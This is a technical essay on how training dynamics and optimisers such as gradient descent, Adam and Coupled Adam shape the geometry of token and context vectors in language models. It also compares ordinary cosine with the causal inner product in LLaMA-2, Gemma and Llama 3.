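At each step, gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the parameters. A model with token vectors γ(y) and context vectors λ(x) makes the same predictions as a stretched copy with token vectors Aγ(y) and context vectors A⁻ᵀλ(x). If g is the gradient for a token vector in the original, the chain rule gives A⁻ᵀg in the copy, so one step moves the copy's vector to Aγ − ηA⁻ᵀg. To keep matching the original, it would have to move to A(γ − ηg) = Aγ − ηAg. These agree for every g only if A⁻ᵀ = A, or equivalently AᵀA = I, which means A is a rotation or a reflection.

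Suppose each vector has a single coordinate. The original has a token at 1 and a context at 1, and the copy has the token at 2 and the context at 0.5, so the logit is 1 in both. If the loss falls at rate 1 as the logit rises, a gradient step with η = 0.1 increases each model's token by 0.1 times its context, and its context by 0.1 times its token. The original's logit becomes 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the copy's becomes 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435, so the two models no longer make the same predictions.

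Training usually starts from vectors whose entries are independent random numbers of equal variance. Rotating these vectors doesn't change their distribution, and gradient descent from a rotated start gives the same result, rotated. Neither the starting distribution nor gradient descent favours a particular direction, so any consistent unevenness in the trained vectors must come from the data. Stretching the starting vectors does change their distribution, making the numbers much larger along some axes. The Euclidean inner product is therefore special because of the training procedure, which starts from vectors spread equally in all directions under Euclidean distance and follows the gradient, the steepest direction per unit of that distance.

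### A quantity that training conserves

Suppose training can adjust every context vector freely. Let F be the matrix whose columns are the context vectors and G the matrix whose columns are the unembedding vectors, so that F'G contains all the logits. Let R contain the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the two factors at the rates

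dF/dt = −GR' and dG/dt = −FR.

The product rule then gives

d(FF')/dt = −GR'F' − FRG' = d(GG')/dt,

so FF' − GG' stays constant throughout training. In the one-coordinate example, it is 0 for the original and 0.25 − 4 = −3.75 for the copy, and no amount of gradient flow can take one to the other. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves this law for any two neighbouring layers with no nonlinearity between them. *Noether* (2021) derives it from the freedom to choose A, much as physicists derive conservation laws from symmetries. The law is not exact for steps of finite size, as *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) points out. The step above takes the copy from −3.75 to −3.71.

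Weight decay of strength w adds −wF to the rate of change of F and −wG to that of G. The difference FF' − GG' then shrinks in proportion to exp(−2wt), so FF' approaches GG'. Without weight decay, the difference stays constant, but a small random start has nearly the same effect because the difference is tiny compared with what training adds.

Balance fixes the angles between tokens. If FF' = GG', then

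(G'G)² = G'(GG')G = G'(FF')G = (F'G)'(F'G).

The matrix G'G holds the dot products between all pairs of token vectors. It is the unique positive semidefinite square root of the matrix on the right, so the logits determine every cosine between tokens. Separate penalties on user and item vectors made cosines unique in the same way in the recommendation models of Steck and colleagues.

If the vectors are initialized randomly at a large scale, training changes them little relative to their length, so they stay almost as isotropic as they began. *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds that training largely preserves the near-orthogonality of random input token vectors, although models with tied embeddings behave differently. Some of the near-orthogonality in a trained model may therefore come from its random initialization.

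In a real model, a network computes the context vectors, so the full law does not apply. In Llama, part of the law still holds for the learned scale gⱼ that the final normalisation applies to coordinate j. Under gradient flow without weight decay, gⱼ² minus the sum of γⱼ(y)² over all tokens y stays constant. This limits how far training can stretch each coordinate, but one constraint per coordinate is far too few to fix the angles.

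### Balanced vectors need not be causal

If the token vectors are balanced and have mean zero, the eigenvalues of Σ are the singular values of the logit matrix divided by the vocabulary size. The ordinary and causal cosines therefore agree on every pair of directions only if the logits vary equally strongly in all d directions.

Weight decay works against this. At balance, its penalty equals w times the sum of the singular values, so it pushes every singular value down with the same force, and the smallest ones reach zero first. In the attention layers of transformers, two weight matrices also act only through their product, and *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports that weight decay at the common strength of 0.1 noticeably reduced the rank of these products. If the same happens to the logits, weight decay balances the two sides but makes Σ less even.

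Balance can also leave separable concepts at the wrong angle. Take four tokens at ±a ± b, where a is the gender direction and b the language direction, so that every combination of gender and language occurs once. Suppose the trained model has four contexts, with these values of λ'a and λ'b:

| Context | λ'a (towards female) | λ'b (towards French) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
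| 4 | −1 | 1 |

Contexts that strongly predict a female word also predict a French one. Let P be the matrix with columns a and b. Then GG' = 4PP', so P'GG'P = 4(P'P)². From the table, P'FF'P has rows (20, 16) and (16, 20). Balance makes P'GG'P equal to P'FF'P, so (P'P)² has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and P'P has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Euclidean cosine between gender and language is therefore 1/2. Their causal cosine is 0, because the vocabulary covers all four combinations of gender and language evenly.

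In this example the Euclidean cosine is nonzero because gender and language are correlated in the contexts. The causal inner product is designed not to depend on such correlations, since separability depends only on which combinations are possible. Gradient descent makes separable concepts orthogonal only if the contexts also have the right pattern.

### A model of text made of concepts

Jiang and colleagues describe one such pattern in a model of two-valued concepts. A token fixes every concept, while a context fixes some and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The data determine the probabilities of the open concepts, conditional on the fixed ones. With seven concepts there are 2⁷ = 128 tokens and 3⁷ = 2,187 kinds of context, and each has its own vector, which training can move freely.

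Some of the results assume that the model has learned certain probabilities, by whatever method. Suppose the model gives the same log odds of female over male in every context that leaves gender open, and these equal the overall log odds in the data. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the vector of each such context, so the two differences are the same vector within the space that these context vectors span. This argument explains parallel word pairs without relying on gradient descent, and it is in line with earlier theories of word embeddings.

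The condition holds if all the concepts are independent. For a concept with k direct neighbours in the graph of dependencies, a weaker version of the theorem shows only that the differences lie in a space of at most 2ᵏ dimensions. The theorem doesn't cover contexts that fix gender, because the log odds are infinite there. If male and female words are equally common, the shared vector is zero, so the theorem doesn't determine a gender direction.

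The result that matched representations put concepts at right angles also depends on learned probabilities. Jiang and colleagues state it for concepts with no chain of dependencies between them, but the argument does not need that assumption. For example, "king" and "queen" are both English, so learning that the next word is English divides both their probabilities by the probability of English. The odds between them therefore stay the same, even if most English text is about men.

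In this model, matched representations make all concepts orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are dependent. Dependence affects the lengths of the differences instead, so "reine" minus "roi" can be longer or shorter than "queen" minus "king". The concepts are orthogonal because a context in the model can change the odds of "queen" over "king" only by fixing gender outright. Real contexts often give partial evidence that shifts the odds a little. If they shift the odds for gender and language together, the cosine can be 0.5, as in the balanced example.

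### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent matters for the zero probabilities that the log-odds theorem leaves out. Let δ be the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king", and let u and v be the vectors of a context that fixes only "female" and a context that fixes only "male". The model should give "king" no probability in the female context and "queen" none in the male context, so exp(−u'δ) and exp(v'δ) should both go to zero. δ therefore acts as the weight vector of a linear classifier that must put u on the positive side and v on the negative side.

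Many directions of δ would do this. With u and v held fixed, gradient descent on the sum of the two exponentials converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the classifier as far as possible from its nearest mistake. For u = (1, 2) and v = (−3, 0), this is the direction (1, 1), whose dot products with u and v are 3 and −3. "Woman" minus "man" faces the same two contexts, so it converges to the same direction, and the cosine between the two differences approaches 1. (The theorem asks only that u and v differ. They must also not be positive multiples of each other, or no direction separates them.)

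When training moves both sides, they also turn towards each other. Consider one context vector u and one token difference δ with the loss L = exp(−u'δ). Each gradient step gives

u ← u + ηLδ and δ ← δ + ηLu.

Adding and subtracting these updates shows that each step multiplies u + δ by 1 + ηL and u − δ by 1 − ηL. Suppose u starts at (1, 0) and δ at (0, 1). Once their sum has tripled and their difference has shrunk to a third, u is (1.67, 1.33) and δ is (1.33, 1.67), and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.98. The conservation law leads to the same result, because uu' − δδ' stays nearly constant while both vectors grow without limit, so they must become alike relative to their size.

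Jiang and colleagues combine the two arguments for a single concept. If the two context vectors and all the token differences start out mutually orthogonal, with equal lengths on each side, gradient descent produces a matched representation, in which the token differences are parallel to one another and to the difference between the context vectors. Random high-dimensional vectors roughly satisfy the starting condition.

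### The simulations

To test this with several concepts at once, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependency graphs, drew each conditional probability from the range 0.3 to 0.7, and sampled combinations of concept values. They hid random parts of each combination and trained the vectors to predict the whole. The vectors had as many coordinates as there were concepts. The table shows average cosines after training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and with Adam.

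| Concepts | Between token differences, SGD | Token against context differences, SGD | Between token differences, Adam | Token against context differences, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.910 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.929 |

These are cosines between differences for the same concept. Directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the differences become long while the dot products between different concepts stay small. The argument from "king" and "queen" gives a more direct reason. Chance is also a less plausible explanation for near-orthogonality here than in a large model, because the cosine of two random vectors in seven dimensions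 has a standard deviation of 0.38.

The pattern held with fewer contexts. For ten concepts and at most 50 ways of hiding them, token differences for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.974. Removing some of the tokens as well had a larger effect, lowering the average cosine between token and context differences to 0.855 for ten concepts and 0.696 for twelve. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to too little training, but missing tokens also create new zero probabilities that could misalign the vectors.

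### How far this is from a language model

In practice, some combinations of concept values will inevitably have no token. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, which is enough to cover every combination of 14 binary concepts but not of 15, which would need 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested would need about 134 million.

The alignment proof covers one concept and two contexts. In real training, thousands of contexts affect the same token vector, and the softmax couples every token to all the others. Jiang and colleagues defend the exponential loss by arguing that driving a probability to zero takes very large logits, so the cases where this happens should dominate the directions of the vectors. This is plausible for "king" after a context that can only refer to a woman, but less plausible for the many contexts in which both "king" and "queen" remain possible.

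Treating context vectors as entries in a lookup table is another simplification, because a transformer computes them with shared weights, so changing the vector for one text changes those for others. The proof also concerns a limit that training approaches slowly. With a context vector of length one held fixed, the length of a token difference grows as the logarithm of training time, so training a thousand times longer adds only about 7. Any unrelated part left over from the random start therefore makes up a slowly shrinking share of the difference.

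For these reasons, the theory explains a tendency towards matched directions but cannot predict how strong it will be. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues found only partial alignment.

### What changes with Adam

Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter and divides the step by the square root of that average. Parameters with small gradients therefore take relatively large steps, and the direction of the overall step depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient is (2, 1), Adam's first step goes along (1, 1), 18 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, the step follows the gradient exactly.

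*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures how much training depends on the choice of axes in matrix factorisation. It rotates the starting vectors, trains, and rotates the results back. For gradient descent, the difference from the unrotated run stayed below one part in 10¹⁵. For Adam, it reached 91% of the parameters' size within 40 steps, and the fitted matrix also changed by about a third. Only swapping coordinates or flipping their signs left Adam's run unchanged. On average, though, no set of axes is better than another, because the random starting vectors have the same distribution in all of them.

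The choice of axes matters more for a whole network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam did significantly worse at training a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 after a random rotation of all the model's parameters.

Adam can still align contexts with tokens. A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. With the loss exp(−u'δ), each coordinate of u moves by η in the direction of the sign of the matching coordinate of δ, and each coordinate of δ moves by η in the direction of the sign of the matching coordinate of u. Once the signs agree, every coordinate of both vectors grows in magnitude by the same amount, so the vectors become parallel. They approach a diagonal of the coordinate axes instead of the direction of their original sum. This fits the high cosines in the Adam runs of Jiang and colleagues.

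Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, blame Adam for anisotropic embeddings. They start from the softmax gradient. If h is the context vector and t the token that came next, each step of plain gradient descent moves token y by

ηh(1 − P(y)) if y = t, and by −ηhP(y) otherwise.

The probabilities add up to 1, so these movements sum to zero and the mean of the token vectors never changes. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the first token is correct, the vectors move by 0.5ηh, −0.4ηh and −0.1ηh.

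Adam breaks the cancellation because it divides each token's update by the square root of that token's average squared gradient, which is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. If the three tokens also occur with frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their movements are proportional to 0.71, −0.63 and −0.32. These sum to −0.24, so the mean moves away from the context vector. Over a training run, the token vectors drift away from the origin together. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's remedy, Coupled Adam, averages the squared gradients over the vocabulary so that every token gets the same scaling, which restores the cancellation. Coupled Adam still scales each coordinate separately, so it doesn't restore symmetry under rotation.

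They trained 125-million-parameter models, varying the optimiser for the token vectors and using Adam for everything else. The last column below is the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity and relatedness, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Optimiser for token vectors | Training tokens | Length of mean vector ÷ average length | Smallest ÷ largest singular value | Correlation with ratings |
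|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| Coupled Adam | 5 billion | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.55 |
| SGD | 5 billion | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.45 |
| Adam | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Coupled Adam | 20 billion | 0.03 | 0.017 | 0.57 |
| SGD | 20 billion | 0.02 | 0.074 | 0.54 |

The effect on raw cosines is large, though it was smaller in bigger models. With 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the correlation was 0.54 with Adam and 0.67 with Coupled Adam. These models have tied embeddings, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect cause a further, smaller drift.

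The Adam results of Jiang and of Stollenwerk are compatible because they concern different quantities. A shift common to all tokens does not affect concept directions. Token frequencies were also much more even in the simulated vocabularies than in real ones. With seven concepts, the most common token can be at most about 380 times as frequent as the rarest. Some of the gain from Coupled Adam may come from removing a shift that one could also subtract after training.

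Whether cosine works for concept directions depends on how unevenly the token vectors vary around their mean. In the SGD rows the mean is almost zero, so the singular values closely reflect this variation. A singular-value ratio of 0.155 corresponds to κ ≈ 42, at which two perpendicular directions can have a causal cosine as high as 0.95. Adam is therefore not the only source of anisotropy. The ratio also halved between 5 and 20 billion training tokens, so the variation became more uneven with more training.

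AdamW, the usual variant of Adam with weight decay, applies the decay as a separate step, without rescaling it (*Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, 2026). As in plain gradient descent, this step shrinks any imbalance between context and token vectors. But Adam's gradient steps do not satisfy the conservation law and can create new imbalance.

### From the statistics of text to angles

If training does reach a balanced solution, we still need to know what the logits contain. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, work this out for freely trained context vectors and very weak weight decay. They use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, with a 1 where the token ever follows the context and a 0 elsewhere. They subtract each column's average and find that the singular vectors of the centered table closely approximate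 the directions of the trained vectors. The token and context vectors are both scaled by the square roots of the singular values, as balance requires.

For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest direction separated animals from plants and the next separated mammals from other animals. Stronger directions also emerge earlier in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis prove this for a squared-error loss, where the time a direction takes to appear is inversely proportional to its singular value. A two-layer transformer also learned broad categories first, by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and finer ones between epochs 40 and 200.

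The singular directions are always at right angles to each other, but they need not match concepts a person would name. In samples of children's stories and Wikipedia text, single directions had no clear meaning, but combinations of signs along the top five to seven directions picked out groups such as past-tense verbs and months. The theory also requires at least as many coordinates as tokens, whereas Llama models have many times more tokens than coordinates.

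In word2vec and similar models, dot products are more directly linked to text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) starts from a matrix that records how much more often two words occur near each other than chance predicts. The words' coordinates along each direction form an eigenvector of this matrix, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. With enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors equals the matrix entry for that pair. Words that occur near the same words have similar rows in the matrix, and so similar vectors.

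For example, how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and this symmetry places their vectors around a circle. If we consider only this circle, neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, months three apart have a cosine of 0, and months six apart have a cosine of −1. Karkada and colleagues find the same shape in large language models. In word embeddings of moderate dimension, the circle persists even after they remove every sentence that names two months, because many other words also vary with the season.

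Whitening can destroy this kind of similarity. The circle dominates because its eigenvalues are the largest, and whitening makes all directions equally strong. If the twelve months were the whole vocabulary, whitening would give every pair a cosine of −1/11, so March would be no closer to April than to September. The effect would be weaker in a real vocabulary, which has many other words, but the causal cosine would still remove differences in strength between directions that ordinary cosine keeps.

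Long training can produce the same evenly spaced arrangement without any whitening. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on inputs with a colour and a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". Each of the eight combinations had its own label, and the labels didn't show that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Even so, by epoch 30, context vectors were more alike when their inputs shared a colour or shape. By epoch 10,000, the largest models had moved towards equal distances between all labels. When the distances are equal, the difference between red circle and blue circle is perpendicular to the difference between red square and blue square, so colour no longer has a single direction.

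This does not contradict the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, where contexts leave some concepts open and so have several possible next tokens. Their vectors also had too few dimensions to keep all tokens equally far apart. The simulation with three concepts had eight tokens, which would need seven dimensions, but its vectors had three. Zhao and colleagues argue that most long contexts in real text occur only once, with a single next token, which is closer to their own experiments than to those simulations. But language models usually see most of their text only a few times, not 10,000, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how far the late stage applies to these models.

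## How well do the two measures agree in Llama and other models?

In LLaMA-2-7B, cosine similarity and the causal cosine both place most separable concepts nearly at right angles, but they give different results for word frequency and for related pairs of languages. In Google's Gemma-2B, ordinary cosine similarity does much worse than the causal cosine. Two later studies apply the causal inner product to Llama 3, but neither reports ordinary cosine similarities for the same directions.

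### The comparison in LLaMA-2

In an appendix to their paper on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues computed the absolute cosine between every pair of their 27 concept directions, once with the Euclidean inner product and once with Σ⁻¹. Each direction is an average of differences between word pairs, which doesn't depend on the inner product, so the two sets of cosines differ only in how they measure angles.

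The results appear as colour maps, so they give a pattern rather than an error rate. Most separable pairs were close to zero on both maps, to the authors' surprise. They still judged the causal inner product clearly better, because of two errors in the Euclidean map:

- The direction from frequent to infrequent words, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible", had a high Euclidean cosine with many concepts that can vary independently of it. The causal cosines were much smaller.
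- English/French had a low Euclidean cosine with the other three language pairs. The causal cosine picked up the overlap with the two pairs that also involve French.

The error with English/French matters because related pairs are the harder test. If the three languages are equally distinct from one another, English/French and French/German should have a cosine of about −0.5, but ordinary cosine did not show this relation.

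A single direction of high variance could produce both errors. Suppose the unembedding vectors have a variance of 16 along an axis that mostly reflects how common a word is, and a variance of 1 along every other axis. Many concepts will have a component along the frequency axis, because one side of their word pairs tends to be more common than the other. For instance, about 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, so it contained "April" far more often than "avril". If the frequency direction is (1, 0) and another concept's direction is (0.5, 0.87), their Euclidean cosine is 0.5 but their causal cosine is 0.14.

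The same axis can hide a relation between languages. If English is at (4, 0, 0), French at (0, 1, 0) and German at (0, 0, 1), again with a variance of 16 along the first axis, then French minus English is (−4, 1, 0) and German minus French is (0, −1, 1). Their Euclidean cosine is −0.17, because the −4 in the first difference outweighs the 1 that comes from French. Their causal cosine is −0.5.

This is a guess about LLaMA-2, but it is easy to check. If v is a frequency direction of length one, the variance along it, v'Σv, can be compared with the average eigenvalue of Σ.

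Park and colleagues suggest that initialisation, or some implicit regularisation during training, favours unembedding vectors with a roughly isotropic covariance Σ. They did not test this. Nguyen and Leng gave a similar reason for their results with LLaMA-2 chat models. Near-orthogonality on both maps is weak evidence for this explanation, because in so many dimensions even a very uneven Σ usually changes right angles only slightly. The two errors are evidence against it, because an even Σ would not produce differences large enough to see on a colour map. Σ is probably fairly even in most directions and quite uneven in a few that matter for these concepts.

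### Cosines between single word pairs

Jiang and colleagues used the same 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, but took ordinary cosines between the differences for individual word pairs and averaged them. Differences for the same concept were clearly aligned, and those for separate concepts were almost orthogonal. This pattern resembled the one in their simulations.

This agrees with the Euclidean map, but comparing individual word pairs makes every cosine smaller. Suppose each word pair's difference is a concept direction of length 1 plus unrelated noise of length 2. Two pairs for the same concept then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, even though they share exactly the same concept direction. If two concepts have directions with a cosine of 0.5, their word pairs will have an average cosine of 0.1. Averaging 30 differences for each concept before taking the cosine would give 0.44. Park and colleagues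 also averaged first, using however many pairs they had for each concept. An almost black square on the map of Jiang and colleagues is therefore compatible with a moderate overlap between the underlying concepts.

### Do context vectors point the same way?

If a concept's direction among context vectors matched its direction among unembedding vectors, the Euclidean inner product would be a causal inner product for that concept and the concepts separable from it. Jiang and colleagues looked for this match in LLaMA-2 using two kinds of sentences.

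For translated sentences, each language pair's context direction aligned best with its own token direction, slightly less well with those of related language pairs, and less well still with those of unrelated concepts.

The translations are loose. For example, the German sentence "Ich hasse die Spazierfahrten" (I hate going for drives) is paired with the Spanish "No me gusta salir en coche" (I don't like going out by car), which is milder. Averaging over many sentences reduces this noise but doesn't remove recurring differences, such as those caused by a translator's habits.

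The other test used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and require some knowledge of the world to interpret. For example, replacing "weak" with "heavy" in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" changes who "he" refers to. Jiang and colleagues compared the difference between the two context vectors with the difference between the unembedding vectors of the words that changed.

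| Comparison | Average cosine | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Context and token differences from the same sentence pair | 0.042 | 0.161 |
| Context and token differences from separate sentence pairs | 0.011 | 0.081 |

Matching pairs did better, as the theory predicts, but a cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of 87.6 degrees. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, that cosine is less than three standard deviations from zero.

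The test also fits the theory poorly. Jiang and colleagues kept sentences in which the changed word comes near the end, but a context vector computed after "weak" helps to predict the words that follow it. The theory concerns contexts that come before the choice and make one of the two words more likely. It does not require a model that has just read "weak" to favour "weak" over "heavy" as the next word. The low cosines are therefore little evidence against matched representations.

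Comparing the same context differences with the 27 averaged concept directions gave larger values. The top three were:

| Words that differ | Closest concept | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| woman, baby | male/female | 0.311 |
| wide, narrow | small/big | 0.309 |
| short, tall | small/big | 0.303 |

These are the highest of many comparisons, but each is about 19 standard deviations from zero, too far to be due to chance. Whether the matches are correct is a matter of judgement. Jiang and colleagues find them reasonable. The two about size are reasonable, but "woman" and "baby" differ at least as much in age as in gender.

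The highest of these cosines corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees, compared with about 11 degrees for a cosine of 0.98 in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of natural language, and add that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. An uneven Σ would also contribute, but a random matrix of this size would account for only about 21 degrees. LLaMA-2 therefore shows some alignment between the two spaces, but far too little to explain why ordinary cosine works as well as it does on the token directions.

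### Gemma-2B, where ordinary cosine fails

Park and colleagues drew the same two maps for Gemma-2B. Separable concepts were again approximately orthogonal under the causal inner product. They wrote that the Euclidean map "doesn't capture semantics".

A later test with categories gave the same result. In their paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues tested the prediction that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the vector for "mammal" minus "animal", and likewise for other categories. With whitened Gemma vectors, the cosines were close to zero across WordNet's noun categories. They were no longer close to zero when the team repeated the estimate with vectors that were centred but not whitened, which keeps the Euclidean inner product. For comparison, if the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between "animal" and "mammal" minus "animal"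 would be −0.71.

Gemma's ordinary geometry may still reflect a hierarchy of meanings, even though ordinary cosine fails the orthogonality test. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that the axes of greatest variance in word2vec vectors separate broad categories, while axes with less variance separate narrower ones, and that this pattern extends to large language models. It traces the pattern to how often words occur near each other, and concludes that hierarchical geometry need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. This kind of hierarchy depends on differences in variance between axes, which whitening removes.

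### Do tied embeddings explain the difference?

Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's result may be due to its tied embeddings, which may make the origin of its unembedding vectors meaningful. Gemma uses the same vectors for its inputs, so shifting them all would also change every input. Unlike GPT-2, Gemma has no learned position vectors that could offset the shift.

The explanation does not account for the map, however, because moving the origin does not change the 27 concept directions. Category vectors do depend on the origin, but centring them did not make the Euclidean test succeed. If tying is responsible, it must do so by affecting how unevenly the vectors spread around their mean.

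It might do so because one matrix has two jobs. A token's vector must tell the first layer which token it is reading, and must also score that token as a possible continuation. Some directions could then have a large variance because the early layers use them, whatever their role in the output. Neither paper tests this, and Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B differ in many other ways:

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma-2B |
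|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Google |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | About 256,000 tokens |
| Coordinates per vector | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | 3 trillion tokens |
| Input and output matrices | Separate | Tied |

Because the two models differ in all these respects, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of tying. The number of coordinates is an unlikely cause, since it raises the standard deviation of a random cosine only from 0.016 to 0.022. The final normalisation is harder to rule out, because folding its learned scale into the unembedding vectors changes ordinary cosines but not causal ones. If the original Gemma's scale is as uneven as Gemma-2's, its Euclidean map could look quite different after folding, either better or worse.

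### Which Llama models have tied embeddings?

The Llama family would allow a better test because it contains both kinds of model. LLaMA-2-7B has separate matrices. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, list the Llama 3 models:

| Llama 3 model | Input and output matrices |
|---|---|
| 1B | Tied |
| 3B | Tied |
| 8B | Separate |
| 11B-Vision | Separate |
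| 70B | Separate |

The pattern makes sense given the sizes of the matrices. A second matrix would add 394 million parameters to the 3B model (128,256 tokens times 3,072 coordinates), about an eighth of its size. In the 70B model, which uses 8,192 coordinates, the second matrix has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total. LLaMA-2-7B has two separate matrices, like the larger Llama 3 models, so extending a finding about its unembedding vectors to the 1B and 3B versions requires more caution.

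Lee and colleagues measured how closely ordinary cosines agree between models. They picked 20,000 tokens at random, computed the cosine for every pair (about 200 million pairs) in each model, and correlated the results between models. They did this within three families whose members share a tokenizer: GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

The correlations were high for GPT-2 and for the unembedding vectors of Llama 3, even though their vectors have different numbers of coordinates. Training a Llama 3 base model further to follow instructions barely changed the cosines, and the correlation between the two versions was always close to 1. The input vectors of the untied Llama 3 models did not agree well, and neither did the Gemma 2 models.

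The unembedding cosines of separate Llama 3 models agree. There would be no reason to expect this if training produced a random one of the many sets of vectors that give the same predictions, so something in the training procedure or the data evidently makes certain angles more likely. Part of the reason may be that models within a family share much of their training data, as Lee and colleagues assume.

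The results also suggest that tied embeddings don't fully explain Gemma's behaviour and that some other feature of Gemma may contribute. All the GPT-2 models and the two smallest Llama 3 models have tied embeddings, and their cosines agree well with those of related models, whereas the Gemma 2 models are also tied but show no such agreement. This evidence is indirect because it concerns cosines between tokens in Gemma 2, while Park and colleagues tested concept directions in the first Gemma.

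Ordinary and causal cosines can disagree within a model even when correlations between models are high. Adding 0.3 to every cosine in one model would leave that model's correlations with the others unchanged. Two models could also have the same uneven Σ, up to a rotation, and so make the same errors about word frequency.

Lee and colleagues also transferred steering vectors between models. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's, then applied it to vectors that steer the first model's hidden states. The mapped vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B could steer the 8B model. A linear map need not preserve cosines, but one fitted to unembedding vectors also fits context vectors only if it is a rotation, apart from scale. Its success with steering vectors therefore hints that the Llama 3 spaces differ by roughly a rotation and a change of scale,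 which would preserve cosines. This evidence is only suggestive because the models have different dimensions and the steering takes place in earlier layers, where the theory doesn't apply.

### Llama 3 and other recent models

Park and colleagues also found the predicted right angles between noun categories in Llama-3-8B when they used whitened vectors. They tested unwhitened vectors only on Gemma, so their result doesn't show whether the causal inner product is necessary for Llama-3-8B. Ordinary cosine similarity might also work, as it mostly did for word pairs in LLaMA-2.

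Marinov and colleagues computed causal cosines between 28 language pairs in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-4B, a much larger test of the pattern that ordinary cosine missed in LLaMA-2. Each pair shares a language with 12 of the others and no language with the remaining 15. The causal cosines were mostly near zero when two pairs had no language in common. German also overlapped with capitalisation, as it had in LLaMA-2.

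The 28 directions amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests. If each language had a single position in the space, the differences between eight languages would fit in seven dimensions. Marinov and colleagues also report that the four Germanic languages sit roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, with similar languages closer together, and that the Romance languages have a similar arrangement. In a regular tetrahedron, edges that meet at a corner are 60 degrees apart. Opposite edges are at right angles, so the tetrahedron and the near-zero cosines between pairs with no language in common are largely the same finding.

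Marinov and colleagues report that the causal inner product reduces the overlap between language directions. But they show only causal maps for the three models, not Euclidean ones, so the size of the reduction is unknown. It could be large, as in Gemma-2B, or limited to a few concepts, as in LLaMA-2.

Evidence about ordinary cosine in Llama 3 comes from the middle layers. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from antonyms, such as beautiful/ugly and soft/hard, in those layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions were orthogonal and equal in length. Many of these concepts are separable, since an ugly thing can be soft, but ordinary cosine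 does not put them at right angles. Kozlowski and Boutyline did not compute causal cosines, and the usual estimate of the causal inner product from the unembedding vectors has no proven meaning in the middle layers.

Repeating the original comparison on Llama 3 would require only the published weights and a list of word pairs, with no need to run the models. Including the 1B and 3B versions would show whether tied models in the same family behave like Gemma. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a forum post that reran the hierarchy experiments, found the predicted right angles "practically everywhere", including among concepts with no hierarchy. For this reason, the result would need a baseline as well as a second map.

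## Is near-orthogonality evidence that a geometry reflects meaning?

Near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts are only weak evidence that a geometry reflects meaning, because almost any two vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and whitening makes them more so. This weakens the case for both ordinary cosine and the causal inner product. Tests on related concepts, held-out words and shuffled vectors are more informative, and several published results pass them.

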